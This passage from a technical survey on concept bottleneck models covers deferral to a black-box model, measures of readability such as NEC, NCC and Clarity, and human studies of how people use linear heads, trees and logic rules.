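For a fixed tree, this gives a separate decision at each leaf. Suppose 100 training inputs reach a leaf, and the majority label is right for 80 of them while the black box is right for 92. Keeping the label gives a loss of 20, one for each error. Deferring to the black box gives a loss of 8 + 100λ, because each deferred input adds a penalty of λ. Deferring is better at λ = 0.10, where its loss is 18, and worse at λ = 0.15, where its loss is 23. The two options are equal at λ = 0.12, the difference between the two accuracies. A designer can therefore read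 λ as the gain in accuracy that would justify giving up an explanation.

A designer can also set a hard limit on the share of inputs deferred. Choosing the leaves then becomes a knapsack problem, in which each leaf has a size and a value and the total size can't exceed the limit. Using λ can in principle miss some of the best solutions, but across 13 datasets it lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average.

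Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways of building the tree:

- **Conversion:** grow an ordinary tree with CART, then decide which leaves should defer.
- **Deferral-aware splitting:** use a version of CART that takes the black box into account when it chooses each split.
- **Exact search:** look for the best whole tree, including its deferrals.

Exact search gained about half a point over greedy splitting on 15 datasets, and deferral-aware splitting gained about the same. So neither did much better than conversion, which needs only standard software.

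A theorem helps explain why the difference is so small. For yes/no labels, and for any limit on the share deferred, the error of a converted tree exceeds that of the best possible deferring tree by at most

R(1 − 2R*) + δ + α.

Here R is the error of the CART tree before it can defer, and R* is the lowest error of any tree that never defers. δ measures how far the choice of deferring leaves falls short of the best choice, and α measures how unevenly the black box's mistakes are spread over the inputs. If CART finds the best tree and δ and α are zero, the bound is R*(1 − 2R*). This is largest when R* is 25%, where it equals 12.5 points, and it falls to 4.5 points when R* is 5%. The proof compares the trade-offs that a designer can reach by varying λ, including mixtures of them. It doesn't cover tasks with many classes, such as CUB.

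The condition on α matters most. In one constructed dataset, the black box is always right on one half of the inputs and guesses at random on the other. It is wrong on 25% of all inputs, all in the second half. If the mistakes were spread evenly, that half would contain only 12.5 of those 25 percentage points, so α is 0.125 and the guarantee becomes much weaker. The feature that separates the halves carries no information about the label, so splitting on it has no benefit under ordinary CART's criterion. Deferral-aware splitting and exact search clearly did better than conversion on this dataset.

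On CUB, Schwartz and colleagues grew a tree of depth 8 on the 112 hard concepts and let it defer to an image network with about 22 million parameters. When the tree labeled 57% of the photographs, this hybrid matched a concept bottleneck model with soft concepts and a neural head of about 60,000 parameters. For those 57%, the path through the tree fully explains the label. However, the tree doesn't match the neural head by itself, because the hybrid sends the other 43% to the image network, a much larger black box that takes the pixels as input.

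A reader can also see from the tree why it defers an example. The green and belted kingfishers from the earlier example take different branches at the test for a grey back. The tree classifies the green kingfisher itself. For the belted kingfisher, it also tests forehead colour and bill shape, then defers to the black box, which identifies the bird correctly. Before using the model, a person can list every path that ends in a deferral.

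Interventions work differently on deferred inputs, because the black box ignores the concepts. A correction can change only where the input goes, and only if the corrected concept is on its path. For example, if someone marked the belted kingfisher's back as not grey, the bird would follow the green kingfisher's branch, and the tree might name the wrong species.

### Which inputs stay unexplained

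Even when the interpretable part of a model covers 90% of inputs, people may most want an explanation for the other 10%. In the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, even the original black box often got the leftover inputs wrong, so an explanation there would be especially useful for catching mistakes. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* has a similar problem, because its side channel is mainly used for classes that the concepts can't predict.

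With deferral by λ, a leaf defers when the black box is much more accurate than the majority label, not when the inputs are hard for both. Suppose the majority label is right for 50 of 100 inputs and the black box for 52. With λ = 0.10, keeping the leaf gives 50 errors, while deferring gives 48 errors plus a penalty of 10, for a total of 58. The tree therefore keeps the leaf and gives a clear explanation for a label that is wrong half the time. The deferred inputs may be ones that the black box handles well, and then the missing explanation matters less for catching errors. It still matters if someone needs a reason for the decision, such as a patient who has to choose a treatment.

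Knowing that an input is hard is useful even without an explanation. Later experts receive harder inputs, so Ghosh and colleagues used the order of the experts to choose where to intervene. Correcting 20 concepts on the inputs of the last two experts raised accuracy on CUB from 91% to 96%. Concept corrections can't help with inputs that go to the final black box, which predicts from image features rather than concepts. A hospital could send those cases to a doctor instead and use the readable model only for the rest.

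Average coverage can also hide which classes go unexplained. If 60 of 1,000 skin lesions are malignant, a model with 94% coverage could explain every benign lesion and none of the malignant ones. A designer should therefore report both the coverage for each class and the black box's error rate on the inputs it receives.

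## Measuring how readable a label predictor is

Coverage measures how many inputs the readable part of a hybrid model decides, but not how hard those decisions are to follow. Researchers usually measure that difficulty by counting parts of the model, such as nonzero weights, tests on a path or terms in a formula. A model can have a low count even if nobody understands it, so it matters what each count leaves out.

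### Counting weights

For a linear head with a weight matrix W, C classes and K concepts, Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts as

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0],

where i runs over the classes, j runs over the concepts, and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Comparing models at the same NEC matters because enough random concepts can match real ones. ANEC-5 is a model's accuracy at an NEC of 5, and ANEC-avg is the mean of its accuracies at NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

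NEC is an average over classes, so some classes can have more weights to read than others. In VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5, most bird species have about five nonzero weights, but a few have more. NEC also counts a weight of 0.001 the same as a weight of 4.

NEC measures the average number of concepts used per class, so models with the same NEC can differ widely in how many concepts they use overall. LM4CV connects every concept to every class, so at an NEC of 5 it has only five concepts in total. A sparse head for 200 species can use up to 1,000 different concepts at the same NEC. With CLIP features and an NEC of 5, LM4CV scored 3.6% on CUB and VLG-CBM scored 60.4%. This comparison is reasonable for someone who wants to follow one class at a time, but someone who wants to understand the whole model has five concepts to learn with LM4CV and possibly hundreds with VLG-CBM.

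Two heads that always make the same predictions can have different NECs. With a softmax, weights of 4, 5 and −3 from "yellow" to three classes give the same predictions as weights of 0, 1 and −7, but the first set has three nonzero weights and the second has two.

High accuracy at a low NEC doesn't show that the concepts mean anything, since a model with random concepts had a higher ANEC-5 on CUB than a label-free model did. Papers also compare models at different NECs. Du and colleagues use an NEC of about 30, so their accuracies aren't comparable with ANEC-5 scores.

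### Counting contributions

When there are few classes, a limit on NEC also limits how many concepts the whole model can use, as it did for skin lesions. A head with C classes and an NEC of 5 can use at most 5C concepts, which is only five for a yes/no task with a single output. On CUB the limit is 1,000, which doesn't affect the Mechanistic CBM because it has only 278 concepts. De Santis, Tong and colleagues point out that a class may need many concepts even if each image needs only a few. For example, ImageNet's pineapple class includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field.

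Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) therefore counts concepts for each decision. A concept's absolute contribution u to a class is the size of its score times its weight, ignoring the sign. With N images, the measure is

NCC_τ = (1/NC) Σᵢ Σᵣ min{m : u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₘ₎ ≥ τ(u₍₁₎ + … + u₍K₎)},

where u₍₁₎, u₍₂₎ and so on are the contributions to class r for image i, from largest to smallest. In words, it is the average number of concepts needed to reach a share τ of the total absolute contribution. Here is an invented head with a single output, "banana", applied to one photograph:

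| Concept | Standardised score | Weight | Absolute contribution | Running total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 60% |
| "round" | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 90% |
| "soft" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 98% |
| "brown spots" | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 100% |

The head has four nonzero weights, so its NEC is 4. With τ = 0.95, the contributions have to reach 4.75, which takes three concepts. With τ = 0.90, two are enough. In a second photograph, "yellow" might score 2.5 and the other concepts almost zero, so "yellow" alone would be enough. With τ = 0.95, the NCC over the two photographs would then be 2, while the NEC would still be 4.

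With τ = 1, NCC equals NEC as long as no concept score is exactly zero, because every nonzero weight then contributes to the prediction. In models that set many scores to exactly zero, explanations can include far fewer concepts than the NEC. Uyterlinde and colleagues say this sparsity in the scores may confound comparisons between models at a fixed NEC.

Switching from an NEC of 5 to an NCC of 5 helped the Mechanistic CBM most on skin lesions. On CUB and ImageNet, which have many more classes, it gained only about one point.

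De Santis, Tong and colleagues describe an NCC of 5 as meaning that five concepts explain at least 95% of a decision. This description is misleading when contributions cancel. Suppose three concepts contribute +5.0, −4.9 and −0.3 to a yes/no score. The total is −0.2, so the answer is "no". The first two concepts make up 97% of the absolute contributions, so NCC counts only those two. But they add up to +0.1, which would mean "yes", so the omitted third concept changes the answer to "no".

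The result also depends on the baseline the designer chooses for measuring contributions. In an earlier example, "yellow" and "round" contributed 3.8 and −0.4 to a banana's score when measured from zero, and 1.8 and 2.0 when measured from the average. With τ = 0.90, one concept is enough with the first baseline and two are needed with the second, although the prediction is the same.

The published formula averages over every class. On ImageNet, 999 of the 1,000 counts for each image are for classes the model didn't predict, so the explanation a user sees may be much longer than the average. De Santis, Tong and colleagues note that the measure can count only the predicted class instead, which is better for judging explanations of single predictions.

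The chosen NCC level can change which model looks best. On ImageNet at an NCC of 5, a label-free model beat DN-CBM, which takes its concepts from CLIP with a sparse autoencoder, by 62.2% to 60.2%. Averaged over levels from 5 to 30, DN-CBM was ahead by 70.0% to 69.1%.

### Counting tests and terms

A tree's readability is usually measured by its number of leaves, its depth (the longest path) and its average path length. The fruit tree from the section on trees has three leaves and a depth of 2. Half of its eight photographs are bananas, which need one test, and the others need two, so the average path has 1.5 tests. The same tree would have a longer average path if fewer of the photographs were bananas. Path length also counts "yellow above 0.675" and "yellow below 0.825" as two tests, although they involve only one concept.

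*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) collects similar measures for sets of if-then rules, including the number of rules, the largest number of conditions in any rule, the total number of conditions and the number of repeated conditions. The fruit tree can be written as three rules, with at most two conditions per rule and five conditions in total.

Ciravegna et al. and Barbiero et al. measure the complexity of an extracted formula by converting it to DNF and counting its terms. "Term" is ambiguous. Barbiero et al. refer to the terms of the whole formula in their main text, but to the terms in each conjunction in an appendix caption. They report a complexity of 50 for the even-digit formula, so they must have counted every literal. Counting conjunctions, which many logic textbooks call terms, would give 5.

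Barbiero and colleagues also set the limit of what a layperson can handle at about nine terms. They base this on research into short-term memory, not on tests with logic rules.

### Fidelity and consistency

Fidelity, the agreement between an explanation's predictions and the model's, matters only when the explanation is separate from the model. A tree or a linear head is its own explanation, so its fidelity is always 100%.

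An explanation can be short, have high fidelity and still be worthless. A bird-species formula that is never true would still agree with the network about 99.5% of the time, but its fidelity would be zero on the photographs the network assigns to that species. A designer should therefore report fidelity separately for the inputs the network accepts and the inputs the formula accepts.

The consistency score measures how often the same concepts recur across training runs, not how the formulas use them. "Yellow AND NOT round" and "round AND NOT yellow" would count as perfectly consistent, although no fruit satisfies both. The score also favours long formulas, because formulas that include every concept always match, which is how the digit formulas scored 100%. A more informative measure would run the formulas from two training runs on the same inputs and count how often their outputs agree.

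For linear heads, one can compare which concepts have the largest weights, as Espinosa Zarlenga did for two models with 22 named concepts. Two random sets of five from 22 concepts share 1.1 on average. The overlap was 2.0 without the added training loss, which is not far above chance, and 4.3 with it, which is clearly higher than chance would explain.

### Comparing different kinds of predictor

A path of five tests and an NEC of 5 take different amounts of work to check, though they may look equally readable. To check why a linear head with 200 classes and an NEC of 5 chose one species, a person may have to compute 200 scores from 1,000 weights. In a tree of depth 8, a person follows at most eight yes/no tests to reach the label.

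No fixed exchange rate between the counts is possible either, because the shortest form depends on the function. These are the smallest exact versions of two functions of true/false concepts:

| Function | Nonzero weights in a linear head | Tests in a tree | Literals in DNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five concepts are true | 5 | 19 | 30 |
| Exactly one of two concepts is true | impossible | 3 | 4 |

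A designer can still compare predictors, for example by how much a person has to read to follow one prediction. This is the NCC for the predicted class in a linear predictor, the length of the path in a decision tree, or the number of literals in the rule that applied in a rule-based predictor. Even then, the counts are not fully comparable, because reading a literal is easier than multiplying and adding contributions.

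### Clarity

All of these counts ignore whether the listed concepts are really in the image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine length and correctness in one score. A concept is active for an image if its activation passes a threshold, and the score has three parts:

- Sparsity (S) is the share of concepts that are inactive.
- Precision (P) is the share of active concepts that the annotations for that image mark as present. It is zero if no concept is active.
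- Accuracy (A) is the label accuracy when the head uses only the active concepts.

Clarity is their harmonic mean,

3SPA / (PA + SA + SP),

which is low if any of the three is low. They choose the threshold that gives the highest Clarity on validation data.

Panousis and Marcos used it to compare three ways of training a gate that switches concepts on or off for each image. The L1 method penalises the sum of the gate values. The L0 method penalises the expected number of open gates, using a smooth approximation that suits gradient descent. The Bernoulli method treats each gate as a random switch and penalises departures from a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 of being on.

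The concept scores came either from CLIP or from a predictor trained on the annotations. These are the results for CUB with all 312 attributes and the larger of two CLIP networks. The number of active concepts follows from the reported sparsity:

| Concept scores | Gate | Active concepts | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 8 | 17.5% | 68.8% | 0.37 |
| CLIP | L0 | 51 | 15.3% | 83.2% | 0.33 |
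| CLIP | Bernoulli | 14 | 18.2% | 76.4% | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | L1 | 18 | 47.4% | 77.3% | 0.67 |
| Trained predictor | L0 | 49 | 33.9% | 80.0% | 0.56 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 11 | 53.8% | 77.5% | 0.72 |

The most accurate model has the lowest Clarity. Panousis and Marcos attribute this to flexibility, the ability to gain accuracy from concepts that help separate the classes but aren't in the image. For a photograph of a cactus wren, the model with the highest Clarity selected 12 concepts, 6 of them right, while the most accurate model selected 27, 2 of them right.

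CLIP's precision is close to chance. When Panousis and Marcos set the threshold so low that nearly every attribute was active, precision was about 11%, roughly the share of attributes present in a typical photograph. Ordinary concept accuracy doesn't reveal this, because a model that marks every attribute absent would be right about 89% of the time. The CLIP model with the L1 gate scored 88.2% on concept accuracy and the clearest model scored 90.2%, although their precision differs by a factor of three.

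The Bernoulli gate wasn't always the best. The L1 gate had higher Clarity with CLIP scores on SUN, a set of scene photographs with 102 attributes. Panousis and Marcos don't recommend one method over the others and describe their results as indicative.

Clarity barely rewards short explanations, because sparsity is already close to 1 when the concept list is long. If the clearest model used half as many concepts with the same precision and accuracy, its Clarity would rise only from 0.717 to 0.720. Precision also depends on the annotations. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* shows a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, but the annotator marked body and tail concepts as present. Most datasets don't have concept annotations for each image, so Clarity can't be computed for them.

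### The human study behind Clarity

Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people 30 images each, with concepts from eight models. Participants saw each active concept's contribution and whether it supported or opposed the classification. They rated whether the model had classified the image correctly, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). The researchers call a model's mean rating "trust". Its correlation was 0.975 with Clarity, 0.940 with precision, 0.632 with sparsity and −0.468 with accuracy.

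With only eight models, the study can't show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. Models with a trained concept predictor had a mean trust of 0.79 and those with CLIP scores had −0.03, so any measure that separates these two groups will correlate highly with trust. Leaving sparsity out of Clarity gave the same correlation of 0.975, so the study provides no support for including it.

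Trust here means believing the model is right, whether or not it is. The correlation between trust and accuracy was negative but not statistically significant, so the study provides no evidence that people trusted the more accurate models more. It therefore supports Clarity as a measure of how convincing an explanation is, but not of how well it helps people catch mistakes.

### Wrong concepts and missing reasons

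An explanation can score very well on any measure of length and still be nonsense. De Santis, Tong and colleagues show a skin lesion that DN-CBM correctly labelled as a melanoma. The explanation has two concepts, "magnesium" and "ted", and the other 4,094 concepts together contribute nothing.

High concept accuracy doesn't prove that the concepts are right either. In the audit of CUB, the crowdworkers' marks for individual photographs agreed with the species-level labels only about 82% of the time. A concept predictor that predicted only what those workers saw would therefore score about 82% against those labels. Koh and colleagues' model reached 97%, which suggests that it also predicts concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

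A designer can test whether an explanation omits what drove the decision by keeping only the listed concepts, then removing only those, and checking how the predictions change. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ran this test on a model with 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping only the three concepts with the largest contributions gave 79.2%, compared with 54.9% for three random concepts. Removing the top three cut accuracy to 12.9%, compared with 47.8% for removing random ones. On CUB, keeping only the top five gave the model's full accuracy of 76.5%.

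Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal predictions, because new errors can offset corrected ones. Srivastava and colleagues instead measured the share of predictions that changed when they kept only the five largest weights for each class. It was 0.1% for VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5, but 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, which had no limit on NEC.

### What to report together

No single number covers all of this, but a designer can answer the same questions for each kind of predictor:

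| Question | Linear head | Tree | Logic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a person read for one prediction? | NCC for the predicted class | Tests on the path | Literals in the rule that applied |
| How large is the whole predictor? | Nonzero weights, distinct concepts | Tests, distinct concepts | Literals, distinct concepts |
| Does the explanation settle the label? | Share of predictions unchanged with only the listed concepts | Yes | Fidelity for each class, if extracted |
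| Does retraining change the explanation? | Overlap of concepts and signs | Agreement between paths on the same inputs | Agreement between formulas on the same inputs |

Designers should report the predictor's size together with its accuracy and the accuracy of the same design with meaningless concepts. If annotations for individual images exist, they should also report precision. For the first row, the 90th percentile is as important as the average, because the average can be low even when a few explanations are very long. When a network generates or selects the rule, the literals don't explain why it produced that rule, so designers should also report how often the label stays the same without the side channel.

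## Testing label predictors with people

Counting weights or literals shows how much there is to read, but not whether anyone can use it. A test with people can check four abilities:

| Ability | Example with the banana head |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Working out that "yellow" and "not round" lead to "banana" |
| Spotting the model's errors | Noticing that the "banana" is a yellow pepper |
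| Correcting the model | Setting "round" to 0 for a banana photographed end-on |
| Deciding better with the model | Naming more fruits correctly than without it |

Being good at one of the four doesn't imply being good at another. Someone can apply the rule "yellow AND NOT round" perfectly and still accept the pepper. Trust ratings, like those in the human study behind Clarity, measure none of the four, because people may trust a model that is wrong.

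### How many concepts people can check

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The study used a model that classified photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and shops, and explained it with a sparse linear predictor that imitated the model using concepts such as "bed" and "sofa".

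Participants marked each listed concept as present or absent in a photograph, then guessed which of four classes the model had predicted. The screen updated the class scores as they went, so they didn't need to do arithmetic. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example photographs for each class instead. Each group had 25 people who were tested on ten photographs, except the 32-concept group. That group had 50 people, who were tested on five photographs each because the full set was overwhelming.

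| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column uses the class with the highest score given the concepts participants marked. The researchers chose only photographs for which the correct concepts lead to the model's output, so any result below 100% was due to mistakes in recognising concepts. The study therefore shows how well people check concepts against a photograph, not how well they read weights.

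With longer lists, people spent less time on each concept (1.4 seconds with 32, compared with 2.2 with 8) and missed more of them, but their predictions were about as accurate. Their accuracy was at most five points higher than with example photographs, a difference that could easily be chance given standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

The limit of 32 comes mainly from a second task. Participants saw how many of the model's predictions an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts would account for, and chose the one they preferred. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%, which leaves 12% for four. Nearly three quarters therefore preferred 16 or fewer. Nobody tried the recognition task with 64 concepts, so the limit reflects the longest list many people would accept rather than a collapse in their performance. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that developers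 debugging a model may accept longer explanations.

### Why 32 concepts and nine terms are different limits

The limit of about nine terms that Barbiero and colleagues set for logic formulas looks much stricter, but it measures something different because it comes from research on short-term memory. The best-known estimate from that research is that people can hold about seven items at once. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that one item can be a whole group. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are nine items, or three for someone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA.

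The limit of nine applies to the number of terms in one formula, including repeats, on the assumption that a person has to keep them all in mind. The limit of 32 applies to the number of different concepts on a list that stays on the screen while a person checks them one at a time. The formula for even digits has 50 terms but only ten concepts, so it breaks the first limit and meets the second. A sparse head with five weights for each of 200 species meets the first limit for each class but may break the second, because the whole head may use hundreds of concepts.

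### What makes rules slow to use

Lage and colleagues wrote logic rules by hand about which food or medicine suited various aliens, then tested people with them. They used aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and kept 367 after excluding the rest, mostly for failing the practice questions. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a suggested one, or decided whether changing one input would affect the correctness of a recommendation.

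Each extra line in the rule set added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Repeating a condition in several rules had no significant effect. "What if" questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and people got more of them wrong. Asking what an intervention will do is the same kind of question.

People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a definition was written out inside a rule than when it had its own name and line. Some label predictors, such as H-CMR, define some concepts through others, which shortens the rules but may make them slower to use. This slowdown probably doesn't apply to familiar concepts such as "yellow", which need no definition.

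Longer or more complicated rules did not significantly reduce accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so the difficulty may have only slowed them down. The longest rule sets also had just ten lines, not counting definitions.

### Comparing tables, trees, rules and weights

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions test a weighted sum of several inputs. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables, and found them easiest to use. Since a full table is practical only with a few hard concepts, this result favours tables only for small label predictors. The ranking may also depend on the task, since Lage and colleagues cite an older study of games in which people preferred trees to tables.

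Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out by hand the outputs of decision trees, logistic regressions (linear predictors for yes/no labels) and small neural networks. All three kinds of model were trained on the same four artificial tasks. For the linear models and the networks, participants worked through each multiplication and sum on a worksheet. They then had to say what would happen if one input changed slightly.

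The researchers counted the operations a computer needs to produce each output. A tree needs about three per test, so a path of five tests takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. The results fit the common view that trees and linear models are easier to follow than networks. People could not follow the largest networks, even though these had only three hidden units.

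Counting operations lets designers compare a path through a tree with a weighted sum in the same unit, which the usual measures of size don't allow. But the inputs in this experiment were two to five unnamed numbers, such as a = −80. True/false concepts make the arithmetic much easier, and familiar names could help people or tempt them to guess from what they already know.

*Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022) is the closest work on actual concepts. Its label predictor adds weighted products of concepts to the usual weighted sum. Participants saw explanations based on the CUB attributes, either from a linear predictor or from one with products of two concepts, and guessed which species the model had predicted. Dubey and colleagues conclude that their explanations are more faithful than those fitted to a black box afterwards. Both of their predictors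 are sums of weighted terms, though, so the study doesn't compare either with a tree or a set of rules.

### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

Showing people a linear model's weights may help them understand it better without helping them use it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a linear model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Its predictions were nearly always the same in all four versions, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

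People who saw two weights predicted the model's output best. Those who saw eight predicted it worst, behind even those who saw none. Eight is far below the limit of 32 concepts, which suggests that doing arithmetic with weights becomes difficult at a much smaller number than checking a list does.

Seeing a model's two weights didn't make people follow it more closely when that would have helped them, and it made them worse at catching a large error. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Everyone who had a model's help estimated too high a price, but those who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price.

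Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The difference essentially disappeared when the screen showed a note that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights also corrected errors better when they had estimated every price before they saw the model. A designer could likewise ask users for their own judgement first and flag unusual combinations of concepts.

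### Making decisions with a concept bottleneck model

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of whether such a model helps people decide. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. Both models had a linear head on six concepts, three for each class. Participants classified ten items and received no feedback. The model classified eight of the items correctly and two incorrectly.

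Each person had one of four levels of support. The table gives the percentage of items they classified correctly:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and detected concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts that the user can change | 83 | 83 |

Someone who always copied the model would have scored 80%. For emails, all three kinds of support beat working alone. For sparrows, only the two with concepts did so by a statistically significant margin. Showing concepts did not significantly improve on showing the label alone in either study.

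Bogani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that concepts can improve on label-only support under some conditions, but the two favourable results are borderline. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, and its advantage over the label-only group was then only just significant (p = 0.049, against a threshold of 0.05). The people who remained may have been more careful. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, but care may help more when the evidence is visible in a photograph. In the second result, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time when the model misclassified an email, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047).

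How people used interventions depended on the concepts. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones, and were right more often on photographs where they had changed something (88% compared with 79%). With emails, they changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correct ones, and the changes didn't help. Email concepts such as "operational tone" are harder to judge than bird concepts such as "striped chest". When two of the researchers labelled the items independently, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts and 74% of the email concepts.

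An earlier and smaller experiment had less favourable results. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), interventions brought people's answers closer to the model's but didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and could lead people to trust the model too much. Bogani and colleagues point out that the paper's test with laypeople had only 13 participants per condition and used sliders for yes/no concepts.

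Neither study in the 2026 paper varied the head, and participants never saw its weights, so the results can't show that a linear head is better than a tree. But the email instructions depended on the head being linear. They told participants which class each concept predicts, for example that "reply request" predicts a legitimate email. That is enough for a linear head, where a concept's effect doesn't depend on the other concepts. Users would need a longer explanation for a tree or a neural network, where it can.

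The head also received soft concepts, while the screen showed only whether each concept was detected. The instructions therefore had to warn that the same combination of detected concepts could lead to different labels. A head with hard concepts would avoid this, because each of the 64 possible combinations of six concepts would always get the same label.

### Using language models as participants

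Studies with hundreds of people are slow and expensive. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replace the participants with language models, which try to predict a text classifier's outputs in three phases:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and, in most versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. In some versions, it also sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, with or without the concepts behind each one.
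3. It predicts the classifier's output for new texts, without any explanations for them, because those could give away the answer.

The score is the share of outputs the language model predicts correctly. The researchers ran 24,560 versions of the experiment with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They compared ways of finding concepts inside a trained classifier, and the rankings of these methods were similar across three language models. Explanations for individual examples didn't seem to help once the language model had the list for each class.

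Explanations made no measurable difference when the classes had their real names. The language model could recognise a surgeon's biography by itself and apparently ignored the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only after the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". Newer language models are better at such tasks, so hiding the names is probably even more important now.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order. A language model can also process a long list of weights without getting tired, so its score doesn't measure how much effort a person needs to understand a tree or a linear head. The method is more useful for finding explanations that leave out necessary information. If a capable language model can't predict the outputs from an explanation, a designer has a good reason to improve the explanation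 before recruiting people.

ConSim compares sources of concepts, not label predictors. A designer could adapt it by keeping the concepts fixed and changing only the head.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared how well people use a linear head, a decision tree and a set of logic rules over the same concepts. There is even less evidence on heads that generate or select a rule for each input.

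Such a study could use predictors that always give the same outputs, so that only the format differs. It should include functions that are short as weights but long as rules, such as "at least three of five concepts are true", and functions that suit rules better, such as "exactly one of two concepts is true". Otherwise the choice of task could determine which format does better. The study would also need cases where the model is wrong and a group that works without the model, because people who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice its mistakes.
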